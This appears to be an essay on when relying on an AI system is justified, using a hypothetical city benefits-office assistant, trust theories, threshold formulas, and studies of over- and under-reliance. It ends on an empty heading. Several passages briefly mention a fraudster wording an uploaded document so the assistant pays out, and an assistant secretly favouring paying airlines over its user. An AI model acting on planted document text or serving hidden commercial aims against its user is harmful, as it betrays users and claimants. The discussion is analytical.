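# When reliance on an AI system is justified: predictable performance and resistance to repurposing

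## Reliance, trust and the two conditions

Artificial intelligence (AI), in the broad sense common in research, covers machines and software that use algorithms or statistical models for tasks that usually require human intelligence. People act on the output of these systems every day, as when a driver takes the turn that a navigation app proposes or a bank refuses a loan because of a computed score. Wrong output can harm people, including some who did not choose to use the software. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have asked when it is reasonable to act on such output. They have mostly framed the question as one of "trust", and much of their disagreement is about that word.

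### The system and the people around it

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the terms. A city benefits office runs an assistant that answers claimants' questions, drafts decisions on their claims for a clerk to sign, and can issue payments.

The assistant is built on a *model*, which is a large set of numbers fixed by training on data, together with a procedure that turns an input into an output. This model takes in text and produces text, and can do nothing else on its own. The *system* is the model plus everything people have built around it: the standing instructions, the link to the case files and the benefit rules, the filters, the logs, and the clerk's screen. People rarely rely on a model alone, and the same model can be part of a carefully or carelessly built system.

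A system is an *agent* when it takes actions over several steps, through tools such as a browser, a database or a payment service. The assistant works as an agent when it looks up a claim, computes the amount due and sends the money. It does not when it merely explains which form to fill in. (Philosophers often reserve "agent" for a being with intentions of its own. The engineering use of the word makes no such claim.)

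The *developer* builds the system, and the *deployer*, here the city, puts it to use for a purpose. There may be several developers, since one company often trains the model and another builds the product. A *user* works with the system directly, as the clerk does, or a claimant who types in a question. An *affected person* bears the consequences of what the system does, even if she never uses it, like a claimant who applied on paper.

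### Reliance, trust and confidence

To rely on a system is to act on the expectation that it will do a certain thing, with something to lose if it does not. Someone who expects the bus to be late and stays at home is predicting but not relying, because they lose nothing if it comes on time. Reliance also does not require a good opinion of the thing relied on. In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) describes a person who must cross a shaky wooden bridge to escape a hungry tiger, and who relies on the bridge without trusting it.

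The *relying party* is whoever bears the loss. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "relying" a little, because an affected person may have had no say. In *AI and Trust*, the security writer Bruce Schneier observes that people often have no choice but to entrust themselves to whoever holds power over them, and he expects the same to be true of AI.

Most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus an expectation about the other party's motives or commitments. The truster expects the other party to show goodwill or to honour an obligation. One sign of the difference between trust and reliance is how people react when things go wrong. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) contrasts the disappointment of someone whose computer will not start with the betrayal felt by someone whose friend has revealed a secret. It also borrows Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only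 because he fears the law. The women can rely on him, but if they know his reasons they do not trust him.

The employer example also illustrates *confidence*, which is reliance backed by outside assurances. The women count on the law and its penalties, and would lose their grounds for relying on the employer if the penalties were removed. Schneier calls this "social trust". His example is getting into a stranger's car, where the ride company's rules, surveillance and star ratings let driver and passenger expect that neither will attack the other. He lists four supports for trust in a society (morals, reputation, laws and security technology) and argues that laws and technology scale to millions of strangers, but morals and reputation do not.

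Writers use these terms differently. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000) separated confidence from trust in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, but De Filippi et al. (2022) report that he took both to be about expectations, so the distinction drawn above should not be credited to him. That distinction helps readers see where to look for evidence. Someone who eats at a restaurant because inspectors visit it needs to know whether the inspectors really come, but doesn't need to know much about the cook.

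### The dispute over trusting machines

DeCamp and Tilburt, writing about medicine in 2019, said that "applying trust to AI is a category error" because AI does not belong to the class of things that one can trust. Ryan argues this at length by asking whether a machine could satisfy each part of trust. He accepts that people can have favourable expectations of an AI system, that it can be competent, and that people can be vulnerable to what it does. But he argues that the system is not motivated by someone's reliance on it and cannot be held responsible for its actions, so it can neither bear goodwill nor break a commitment. That leaves only prediction from past performance, which some writers call "rational trust". Ryan replies that this is simply reliance. He was arguing against the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines asked for trust in the technology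 itself as well as in the people and organisations behind it.

Several philosophers, whose accounts Viehoff sets out, reject the premise that trust is about motives. For Nguyen, to trust something is to rely on it without stopping to ask whether it will fail, and a climber can trust a rope in this way. Ferrario and colleagues describe a simple form of trust as relying on another party without gathering further information about what it can do. Nickel describes trust as giving discretion to something that ought to serve a certain function. On this account, if a diagnostic program fails, the blame goes to its designer.

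These accounts disagree about what counts as trust, as a much-used example shows. The people of Königsberg supposedly set their day by Immanuel Kant's punctual walks. They merely relied on him according to the motive-based accounts, but on Nguyen's account they trusted him as soon as they stopped checking. Some papers try to reconcile these views. *Keep Trusting* treats trust in AI and trust between persons as distinct notions with a shared core. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* treats trust as a degree of reliance, which is high when the relying party does little monitoring or has strong grounds for thinking the system reliable.

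Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, gives another reason to resist the category-error charge. People increasingly build their plans around AI systems, and the more exposed they are, the more likely they are to feel betrayed when a system fails. Chen admits that exposure alone is not enough, since nobody resents a tornado, and adds that machines get a kind of purpose from the people who design and use them. This seems to help the other side at least as much, because those people are then the obvious ones to resent.

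Some writers place trust in the people behind the machine. Buechner and Tavani think that people can trust mixed networks of humans and machines, and they give an eBay auction as an example. Ryan argues instead that buyers rely on the website and its recommendation software, and trust the company to deal with swindlers. Schneier concludes that regulation should bind the organisations that build and control AI, because a human is always responsible for what it does. Ryan considers the objection that nobody controls a learning system well enough to answer for it, and replies that makers of other products already answer for harm they did not intend.

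This is a persuasive account of blame, but it is less helpful to someone deciding when to rely on a system. An honest and diligent developer can still ship a system that misreads handwritten dates, and a clerk cannot tell from the developer's character which drafts to double-check.

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, go further and argue that moral trust is unnecessary. Their example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores incoming reports of child mistreatment. Above a certain threshold an investigation is mandatory; otherwise a human screener decides, with the score as one piece of information. A wrong score puts the screener, the child and the child's carers at risk, so the screener needs a way to tell good scores from bad ones. They argue that if engineers gave the tool a moral sense, or a morally perfect human replaced it, the screener would be no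 better able to tell whether 15 out of 20 was the right score for a particular family. A second figure for how reliable the score is would help, together with an explanation of what drove the score. They cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues, and by Rechkemmer and Yin, in which such figures affected how far people went along with an AI's predictions.

The core of this argument looks right, but it has limits. Dorsch and Deroy themselves note that it covers only systems trained on data with a ground truth, meaning a known right answer to check against. Open questions that an assistant answers in prose often have no such answer. The screening tool is also an imperfect fit, because its score predicts whether child welfare services will be involved with a family in the long run, and a tool could predict that very well while being mediocre at finding mistreated children.

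They also mistakenly equate a model's confidence with its F1-score. The F1-score is 2PR/(P + R), where P (precision) is the share of flagged cases that the model flagged correctly and R (recall) is the share of true cases that it found. It is calculated over a whole test set, so it is the same for every family. The screener needs a number for the case she is reviewing, such as the probability estimate that the tool's statistical method also produces.

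### What turns on it

Ryan worries that if people speak of trusting the machine, they may come to blame it and overlook the responsibility of the company that built it. Schneier adds that companies profit when customers mistake a service for a friend, and that a system that converses in a warm, confident voice makes the mistake more likely.

Viehoff thinks the critics have missed a drawback of their position. If machines are not the sort of thing one can trust, one cannot distrust them either. A member of the public who objects to a system that a large organisation has imposed on her can then only be told that she need not rely on it, when often she has no choice. He holds that if everyone used the word "trust" in the same way, it would not matter much which way they chose. Since they don't, he leans towards a usage that lets people speak of distrusting machines, though he grants that the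 effects are partly an empirical matter and hard to predict.

The evidence so far suggests that philosophers will not settle by argument how people use the word "trust". Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". People's behaviour also does not closely match the trust they report. In another preprint they describe, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about equally after advice from either.

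Whichever side is right, we still need to know when reliance is justified, because every account in the dispute treats trust as reliance plus something else. If machines cannot be trusted, people can still rely on them, with or without good support. If they can be trusted, it is still a mistake to trust a system that does not do its job, even when trust is the right kind of attitude to take toward it. If we trust the developer instead, the question becomes what the developer has shown about the system. Reliance is *justified* when good evidence about the system supports it, and the evidence must be stronger when more is at stake. Philosophers have several accounts of what that support must consist of.

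### The two conditions

A person who believes in a friend's goodwill has some idea of how the friend will act in situations neither of them foresaw, and some assurance that a third party will not talk the friend into acting against the person's interests. With a machine, both expectations need another basis.

The first condition is that the system performs predictably in the settings planned for it. Chen quotes an engineering definition of reliability as the probability that an item can perform a required function under given conditions for a stated time. A reliability figure for routine claims in English therefore doesn't cover appeals in Somali. Dorsch and Deroy describe reliability as consistent competence, including in relevant situations that have not yet come up. They mention screeners who found the Allegheny tool unreliable because its score seemed to change at random when they reran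 it with no obvious change in the inputs. A predictable system can still make mistakes. For example, a clerk can work well with an assistant that always gets self-employed claimants wrong, provided he knows that it does.

The second condition is that people cannot easily turn the system to their own ends. A record of predictable performance is little evidence of this, because the system may have earned that record while nobody was trying to subvert it. Chen discusses, but does not share, the view that technology is neutral and does harm only when its users have bad ends or act in ignorance. Even on that view, anyone relying on a system has to ask who can direct it, and towards what. It may be a user, an insider, an outsider or the owner; Schneier calls today's internet services "double agents" because they work for the customer and secretly for the company too. A small example is the Allegheny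 tool, whose score, screeners complain, tends to rise as allegations accumulate. Parents in custody battles sometimes report each other repeatedly, so a parent can raise the score without knowing that the tool exists. The condition requires only that repurposing not be easy, because no useful system can resist everyone. How much resistance is enough depends on how badly a successful attempt would harm the people who rely on the system.

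### Three parties, one assistant

In the benefits office the clerk, the claimant and the city all rely on the same assistant, but for different things.

The clerk relies on the drafts. He needs them to cite the right rule and the right facts from the file, or at least to be wrong in ways he can spot in the few minutes he has for each. He risks losing time, and his good name if he signs a bad decision.

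The claimant relies on one answer and one decision. She asks whether a weekend job will reduce her rent support, and takes the job or turns it down based on the reply. She can learn little about her own case from an average over all claimants. She may not know that software drafted the letter she receives, and she has no other office to go to.

The city relies on the assistant's overall performance. It needs the money to go mostly to the people entitled to it, and it needs the decisions to stand up in court. Suppose that the assistant gets 98 drafts in 100 right and that clerks catch half of the errors. One decision in 100 is then wrong, or 500 a year if the office makes 50,000. The city might be satisfied with that rate compared with what its clerks managed unaided, but a wrong decision can cost a household a month's rent.

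The three also differ over who might repurpose the assistant. The city worries about a fraudster who words an uploaded document so that the assistant pays out. The clerk worries that a colleague will use it to look through a neighbour's file. The claimant has reason to worry about the city itself. She asks questions only to get advice, but the city could search them for signs of fraud, and it also decides which safeguards to buy.

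## What makes reliance on an AI system justified

How good a system has to be depends on what happens when it is wrong and on what people would do without it. The assistant in the benefits office has to be better at deciding rent claims, where a mistake can leave a family unable to pay its landlord, than at sorting post, where a mistake means that someone has to redirect a letter.

### The stakes and the threshold

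Let p be the probability that the system does a task correctly, B the benefit if it does, L the loss if it does not, and A the value of the best alternative, such as giving the work to a clerk. On average, relying on the system yields pB − (1 − p)L. This beats the alternative when

pB − (1 − p)L > A

and solving for p gives the threshold that the system has to exceed:

p* = (A + L) / (B + L)

If the alternative is worth less than a correct result (A < B), a larger loss raises the threshold towards 1. If A is as large as B, even a perfect system would add nothing, so no system is good enough.

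Two tasks in the same office can require very different levels of reliability, as some invented figures show. Suppose a letter on the right desk is worth $3 to the office and a letter on the wrong desk costs it $2. A clerk who sorts by hand rarely makes a mistake but uses $2 of working time per letter, so sorting by hand is worth $1 per letter. The threshold for relying on an AI system instead is (1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.6, so a fairly poor system would do.

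Suppose a correct decision on a rent claim is worth $100 and a wrong one costs $1,900, counting the household's lost rent and the appeal. A clerk working alone gets 995 claims in 1,000 right and spends $20 of time on each, so the alternative is worth 99.5 − 9.5 − 20 = $70 a claim. The accuracy threshold is therefore (70 + 1,900)/(100 + 1,900) = 0.985. An assistant that gets 98 drafts in 100 right falls just below it, and sending out those drafts unread would gain the office 98 − 38 = $60 a claim, $10 less than using the clerk.

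Human checking changes the sum. Let a check cost v and catch a share d of the errors, and assume that the clerk corrects whatever he catches. The share of wrong decisions falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − d), and the threshold becomes

p* = 1 − (B − A − v) / ((1 − d)(B + L))

If a check costs $5 and catches half the errors, the threshold drops to 0.975. The assistant exceeds that, and the office gains $75 a claim. But if clerks catch fewer than three in eight errors, the gain falls below $70 and the office would do better without the assistant. Checking is worthwhile when the expected saving, (1 − p)d(B + L), is larger than the cost of the check, v. For rent claims, a $5 check saves an average of $20. For letters with the same error rate, it would save five cents.

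This calculation is the city's, and the claimant's gives a different result. If the alternative succeeds with probability q and costs c to carry out, the threshold without checking is q − c/(B + L). The city saves clerk time, which lowers its threshold. The claimant gets none of that saving, so for her c is zero and the threshold is the clerk's own success rate, 0.995. The assistant with a clerk checking it reaches 0.99. The city gains $5 a claim, while her risk of a wrong decision doubles from one in 200 to one in 100. Reliance on a system can therefore be justified for the deployer but not for the people it affects.

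The formula converts every loss to money and averages over them, which is a crude way to account for an eviction. But it shows why high stakes call for better evidence as well as a better system. Anyone sorting letters needs to know only that p is above 0.6, which a week's experience will show. For unchecked rent claims, the decision changes between 0.98 and 0.99, so a rough estimate of p is not enough.

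### Contracts and warranted trust

A value of p means little until someone has spelled out what counts as success. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) call this specification a *contract* and hold that people trust an AI system only relative to one. A contract can concern accuracy, privacy, equal treatment of different groups, or anything else a user needs, and it includes a context. In the benefits office, the contract might be that the assistant applies the current rent rules correctly to the facts in the file, for claimants with one employer.

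They illustrate the point with a model that is right half the time on a yes-or-no task, no better than chance. Suppose an explanation reveals a pattern in its errors, such as less accurate credit scores for some groups of people than for others. The model's overall accuracy hasn't changed, but a user can now rely on it for some cases and ignore it for the rest. They conclude that the user needs a way to tell the model's correct cases from its incorrect ones. In terms of the threshold, p should be the probability for the individual case.

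A system is *trustworthy* to a contract, in their terms, if it can fulfill that contract. Trust is *warranted* if this capability causes it. In their example, a user trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so she may well be right about the model. But she would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model never fails. They cite work by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

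Researchers can therefore test whether trust in a system is warranted. They measure how much people trust it, then change how well it performs by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with an oracle that is always right, and measure the trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. The benefits office could do this with a practice batch in which ten drafts in 100 are wrong instead of two. If the clerks sign as many as before, they are signing for some reason other than accuracy, perhaps the fluent prose or the backlog.

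The test detects whether trust changes with performance, but not whether the level of trust is right. A clerk who signs every draft from a perfect assistant, and 90 in 100 from one that is wrong half the time, has responded to the difference but still signs far too many of the second assistant's drafts. The test can also miss trust that responds to performance only after a delay. A claimant whose confidence rests on a yearly audit will not react to a change in March until the auditor finds it.

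Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways a system's real ability can lead people to trust it. Trust is *intrinsic* when a user understands how the system reaches its outputs and finds the reasoning sound, as a patient might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. It is *extrinsic* when the user relies on the system's behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. Extrinsic trust is essentially trust in the evaluation, so it is justified only to the extent that the tested cases resemble future ones and the tester measured what the contract requires.

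### A record of true results

Few users can follow how a modern AI system reaches its output, so the justification for relying on it has to come mostly from how it behaves. In 2018, the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a theory for this situation, called *computational reliabilism*. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) explain the theory and try to repair it in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*.

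It builds on an older idea of Alvin Goldman's, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. People with good eyesight are justified in believing what they see, whether or not they know anything about optics. Durán and Formanek apply this to computers. Someone who believes a result is justified if a reliable computational process produced it, even if nobody can follow all the steps. They also expect people to give reasons for thinking the process reliable, and they list four sources of such reasons:

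- verification and validation, which means checking that the software does what its designers specified and that its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which means checking whether the results hold up when inputs or assumptions change
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) gives the example of a program that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. The program might do well on a technical test, but it still wouldn't count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality.

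Schmidt and Blatt object that the user forms the belief, not the computer, so the reliability of the process depends partly on what the user knows. A robot's camera display might label an object "door, 100%". A novice takes this as certain, while a developer who knows the software's limits looks again. They also discuss KIARA, a research project building a rescue robot for hazards such as dirty bombs. The robot maps radiation, but currently only from solid objects. In a contaminated laboratory, a police officer who knows this can use the map safely, while one who does not may walk into danger. The same software is therefore part of a reliable process for the first officer and an unreliable one for the second. Durán has since written that the process includes the setting in which people use an algorithm, though Schmidt and Blatt find that he does not follow this through.

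This objection seems right, and it creates a problem for anyone who buys a system because of its record. A record compiled by the developer's own staff, or by volunteers who have read the manual, only shows how the system performs when those people use it, so the city would need a record of its own clerks using it.

Schmidt and Blatt also complain that Durán and Formanek never say how high the rate of true results has to be. They think it should depend on the stakes, and use a well-known example from philosophy to show why. A man drives past his bank on a Friday, sees a long queue, remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays, and goes home. If missing the deposit would mean a small fine, most people would say he knows the bank will be open. If it would mean disaster, they are inclined to say he doesn't know and ought to check the opening hours.

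Philosophers dispute whether stakes can affect what a person knows. The benefits office does not have to settle this, because in the threshold formula the stakes affect only p*, and the office estimates p from the record. Someone who thinks the man on Friday knows the same in both versions can still agree that he should check in one of them.

The four sources are also not enough to show that the assistant resists repurposing, since a history of honest use is little evidence of how it handles a doctored payslip. Schmidt and Blatt cite an argument by Pawlowski and Barman that standard robustness analysis is not enough either where people may attack the system.

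### When the developer wants something else

An AI system can also have an excellent record by a standard that isn't the user's. For example, a user might ask her assistant to book holidays to her taste when it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to her. Someone who counts completed bookings will put p close to 1, and the user won't notice anything wrong because she never sees the cheaper flight.

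*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) argues that competence is not enough to justify trust. An assistant must be able to do what it is supposed to do, and it must also fit the user's values and interests, which the paper calls alignment. Its developer therefore needs both the skill and the motives to build such an assistant. The paper, written entirely by Google and Google DeepMind staff, accepts that developers have good commercial reasons to please users. But those reasons compete with others, and users seldom know what the developer has optimised the assistant for.

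Jacovi and colleagues deliberately leave the developer out of their definition because trust in a developer is trust between people. A well-drafted contract would cover the holiday case by requiring the assistant to book what the user would choose if she could see every option. But she would have to suspect paid placement before she thought of writing such a clause, and she couldn't tell from any single booking whether the assistant had followed it. Knowing how the developer makes money helps her decide what to test.

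Manzini and colleagues want evidence at three levels because they think no single level is enough. The first is the assistant's design. Developers should evaluate the assistant throughout development and study how people interact with it as well as what it can do. But large models can behave in ways nobody foresaw, and developers cannot anticipate everything users will ask for. An assistant that manages someone's life collects a lot of sensitive information, so users also need to know what the developer does with that information.

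That is a matter of organisational practice, the paper's second level. A developer can publish its commitments, set up internal review, have a separate team test its models, and release documentation precise enough for others to show that it is wrong. Incentives make this difficult, because firms have commercial aims and may have legitimate safety reasons for keeping some details secret. AI also lacks the settled standards of older industries. According to the paper, signing a charter immediately improves a firm's reputation, and breaking it often has few consequences.

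The third level is governance by third parties, which includes regulators, auditors, standards bodies and ways for users to seek redress. Gaps in responsibility can still arise when one company trains a model and another turns it into a product. Even with all three levels in place, the authors regard the evidence as a sign of trustworthiness, not full proof.

Their account is more useful for finding what is missing from a case for reliance than for deciding when the case is complete. They admit they don't settle how much evaluation is enough, and nobody could compute p from a charter and an audit report. They also write mainly about users and developers, but in the benefits office the claimant would need the same three kinds of evidence about the city.

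### Luck and opacity

Imagine that the office tries the assistant on 200 old rent claims and it gets every one right. By chance, all 200 claimants earned far less than the income limit, and nobody notices that the assistant ignores the limit. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, trust in this assistant is unwarranted because it cannot apply the rules. That verdict is right, but only someone who already knew about the fault could reach it. Durán and Formanek's list is more useful in practice. The history of use looks perfect, but a robustness check would expose the fault in minutes, because a tester would only have to raise the income in one file above the limit and run it again. This is a good reason to use the four sources on the list together, and to distrust a case for reliance based only on a track record. Evidence about the developer's motives would not have helped, because nobody in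 this example has bad motives.

Manzini and colleagues distinguish between trust in something that is in fact trustworthy and trust that is reasonable given the available evidence. They use the second meaning because people have only their evidence to go on. Whether reliance is justified likewise depends on the evidence. A city that tested a system on a wide range of claims was justified in relying on it, even if it was unlucky and got a bad result. Testing 200 nearly identical claims would not have justified that reliance, even if the system then worked well.

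Users can also rely on a good system by luck. A clerk who signs an excellent AI assistant's drafts because he likes the layout does no harm now, but if an update makes the drafts worse, he will go on signing them.

An assistant might pass a wide range of tests, including tests of the income limit, even though nobody can explain its individual decisions. The ethicist Alex London, whose argument Buijsman sets out, thinks doctors should accept such systems, because medicine has long used treatments that work for reasons nobody understood, and a system that was easier to explain but less accurate would leave some patients undiagnosed.

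Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues more generally that trust requires only the ability to run a model at will, which is also sufficient for it. Interpretability, the ability to understand a model's inner workings, is neither necessary nor sufficient. Shen treats an AI system as a function that turns inputs into outputs. Judging the system means using evidence about its behaviour to estimate the probability that it will fulfil a contract, which consists of some tasks, a distribution of data, and a rule for telling success from failure. Anyone who can run the system on any input can gather that evidence without looking inside. On complex problems, looking inside is also not enough, because nobody can work out how some programs will behave without running them. Similarly, regulators do not approve a drug on theory alone. Shen concedes that inspection may suffice for very simple models and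 contracts.

The claim that interpretability is unnecessary is convincing in principle but weaker in practice, because it assumes that people can state the contract precisely and obtain test cases that resemble future ones. Shen grants that this can take enormous effort and that interpretability can greatly reduce the data needed. Shen describes an image classifier that used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. If every picture of sauce in the test set includes a spoon, the test will never reveal this, just as the 200 claims never revealed the missing income limit. Someone who could see which facts the model used would spot either fault quickly. The people with the most to lose usually cannot test the model at will. A claimant who receives a letter may not even know that there is a model, which is the bottom rung of Shen's "ladder" of access.

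Shen's argument is also about p, but the office's calculation depends on d as well. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) compares AI systems with MRI scanners. Radiologists learn to notice when a patient hasn't held their breath, and know that the image will be inaccurate. Most AI systems give no comparable sign of failure, so users must rely on an overall accuracy figure. A clerk who knows that two drafts in 100 are wrong, but has nothing to indicate which two, can find them only by redoing the work.

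Buijsman adds that people need reasons to correct mistakes. A claimant who accepts every fact in her file may still dispute the reasoning, which she can't do if all she has is an accuracy figure. For serious decisions, he recommends giving opaque systems roles in which a human can explain the final decision without appealing to the system's output. An assistant that picks out files for a second look and leaves the clerk to decide and write down why would fit. It would also save less clerk time, so the case for it would be weaker by the city's calculation.

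### Whether people rely as the evidence suggests

Researchers in the 1980s found that people followed computerised decision aids even when the advice was clearly wrong. Operators in other settings ignored control systems they should have heeded. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) trace this history in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, and criticise researchers for still confusing appropriate trust with appropriate reliance. Trust can change with little effect on reliance. In a 1994 study they describe, Bauhs and Cooke told people more about an expert system. People's confidence then matched the system's reliability better, but they were hardly more willing to take its advice.

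Many experiments use a *judge-advisor* design, in which a person answers a question, sees advice, and answers again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures of how much people follow the advice, whether or not they are right to follow it. The *switch fraction* is how often people change their answer to the one advised. The *weight of advice* is how far they move towards the advised answer, as a fraction of the gap between it and their first answer. A clerk who estimates a payment at $400, sees the assistant's figure of $500 and settles on $475 has given the advice a weight of 0.75.

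To find that out, researchers have to look at who was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme for classification tasks that covers the cases where exactly one of the two was right at the start:

| First answer | AI advice | Person keeps the answer | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

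Two rates summarise the table. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of upper-row cases where the person keeps their own answer, and *relative AI reliance* is the share of lower-row cases where the person switches to the AI's. Someone who follows every piece of advice scores 0 on relative self-reliance and 1 on relative AI reliance.

The benefits office needs a somewhat different measure from these rates, because its clerks start from the assistant's draft and never record a first answer of their own. The relevant figure is d, the share of wrong drafts that they correct. This is closer to the broader usage in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), where over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. All these measures depend on outcomes. If a clerk signs a draft that every document supports, but it is wrong because an employer misreported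 someone's wages, he counts as over-relying even though his reliance was justified. Some advice can't be measured this way because it has no agreed outcome. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer, and cites evidence that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion.

Where researchers have measured both, reliance has followed performance only loosely. Buijsman reviews several experiments, most of them on models that are now old. Yin and colleagues (2019) gave laypeople a series of prediction tasks with a model's help. Participants told that the model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those told it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time. Halfway through, participants learned how well the model had done. Agreement then settled at around 75% for a model that had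 been right 55% of the time, and at 85 to 90% for one that had made no mistakes. This is close to the manipulation test, and the shift in agreement is small for such a large difference in performance. The agreement figures overstate blind trust, though, because people often reach the same answer as a model on their own.

Spatola (2024) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that supplied either answers alone or answers with explanations. People who saw only answers relied on it more. When the chatbot's accuracy later fell, they kept relying on it as much as before, so by the manipulation test their trust was unwarranted.

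Under-reliance is also common. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews, with advice from a system that was 86% accurate. When the advice contradicted them, participants kept their own answer 72% of the time. Buijsman reports that accuracy was 55.5% without the system and 53.9% with it, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If people switched in 28% of disagreements, regardless of who was right, their accuracy should have risen by eight or nine points. Either they switched mostly when the advice was wrong, or the two accuracy figures do not measure the same people before and after advice. This uncertainty makes the 72% figure safer to rely on than the accuracy figures.

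The most troubling result for the city comes from a study of professionals. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 recruiters assess 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse overall, spent less time on the task and clicked less than those with a 75% accurate one. Experienced recruiters thought more independently, which helped them with the weaker system but hurt them with the better one.

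If benefits clerks behave like those recruiters, d will fall as p rises. An office that replaces its 98% assistant with a 99% one will still get one decision in 100 wrong if its clerks then stop catching errors, and it will still be paying for the checks. This is an extrapolation, since no experiment here used a system as accurate as 98%, but a clerk who sees one bad draft in 50 gets little practice at finding them.

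Training, an obvious remedy, can backfire. In a study of 758 management consultants by Candelon and colleagues (2023), those who used GPT-4 on a business problem it handled badly did 23% worse than those without it. The drop was 29% for those who had received a short training in using the model and 16% for those who had not. Newer models would probably do better on the problem, but it is less clear that a short course would now make people more careful.

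Explanations also have mixed effects. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) reports a finding by Kim and colleagues (2025) that explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People were better at telling the two apart when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency in the explanation. A draft that links each figure to its payslip would probably help the clerk more than a paragraph of reasons.

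## The planned setting and where it ends

The benefits office found that its assistant gets 98 in 100 rent-claim drafts right. That figure came from particular claims, handled by particular clerks using one version of the software. It supports relying on the next draft only if the next claim is similar enough to those. To judge that, the office needs a written description of the system's *planned setting*, meaning the tasks, users, inputs and conditions it was designed and tested for.

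### Failure, envelope and evidence

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply to AI the methods that engineers use to keep machines dependable. They hold that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with three things, which they draw as a triangle:

- a *failure definition*, which covers wrong results and also unacceptable ways of reaching them
- an *operational envelope*, which describes the intended users, the inputs, the tools that the system depends on, the drift that its builders expect, and the attacks it may face
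- *evidence*, from tests before deployment and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards

The figure of 98 in 100 means little if any of these is missing. Without a failure definition, for example, nobody knows whether a draft that awards the right amount but cites the wrong rule counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues would count it as one, because for systems that generate text they treat a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure. They treat it as a success when such a system notices that it lacks support and passes the case to a person. This is sensible, because otherwise the assistant would be penalized for sending hard claims to a clerk. The rule about invalid reasoning is harder to apply because, as they point out, the reasoning that a model writes down may not be what produced its answer.

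Jacovi and colleagues' contract already states what counts as success and in what context. The triangle adds evidence that is valid only while the conditions stay materially the same. If the model, instructions, tools or workflow change, someone has to retest whatever the change affects.

Pan and colleagues fill in such a case for self-driving cars that four companies tested in California. The table shows it beside an invented case for the benefits office.

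| Part of the case | Cars in California | Benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Driving on public roads under the state's rules for testers | Drafting decisions on rent claims for a clerk to sign |
| Envelope | California public roads, December 2017 to November 2019 | Claims in English, under this year's rules, nine in ten from employees |
| Failure | The car leaves autonomous mode | A wrong amount, a wrong rule, or a payment that no clerk has signed |
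| Evidence | Failure and mileage reports that the state requires | 2,000 old claims that senior clerks decided again, and a monthly sample of new ones |
| Known limits | Misses dangerous driving when nobody takes over | No appeals among the test claims |

The companies reported 479 failures in that period, but a failure was not defined as a crash. A car that rarely left autonomous mode could still drive dangerously, and nobody had claimed that a low failure rate meant a low crash rate.

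### Operating domains and intended purposes

Engineers of automated cars call the envelope an *operational design domain*. SAE International's standard J3016 defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function. These can include weather, geography, time of day and type of road. For example, a car might drive itself only on mapped motorways, in daylight, below 60 km/h.

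The standard also covers what happens when a car is about to leave its domain. At level 3 of the standard's scale, the car signals a human to take over, and the human has to be ready. At level 4, the car must reach a safe state by itself if nobody responds. This works because a car can often detect the limit of its domain with a rain sensor or a map. The benefits assistant has no such sensor for a type of claim that its testers never thought of, so it may produce a draft that looks like any other.

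The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, bases a system's planned setting on what the provider (roughly, the developer) declares. Article 3 defines *intended purpose* as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use specified in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose which may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". A tired clerk who feeds the assistant the wrong type of claim is misusing it in this sense, even without bad intent.

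An operational design domain describes what engineers designed the system for, an intended purpose describes what the provider has declared it is for, and the evidence in Pan and colleagues' triangle shows what someone has tested. These can differ a great deal. A provider that advertises help with "all housing benefits" in a brochure widens the intended purpose without testing anything more. People who rely on the system should go by what has been tested. The idea of foreseeable misuse is still useful to them, because it stops a developer from declaring a very narrow purpose and ignoring what people will obviously do with the product.

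### A different population

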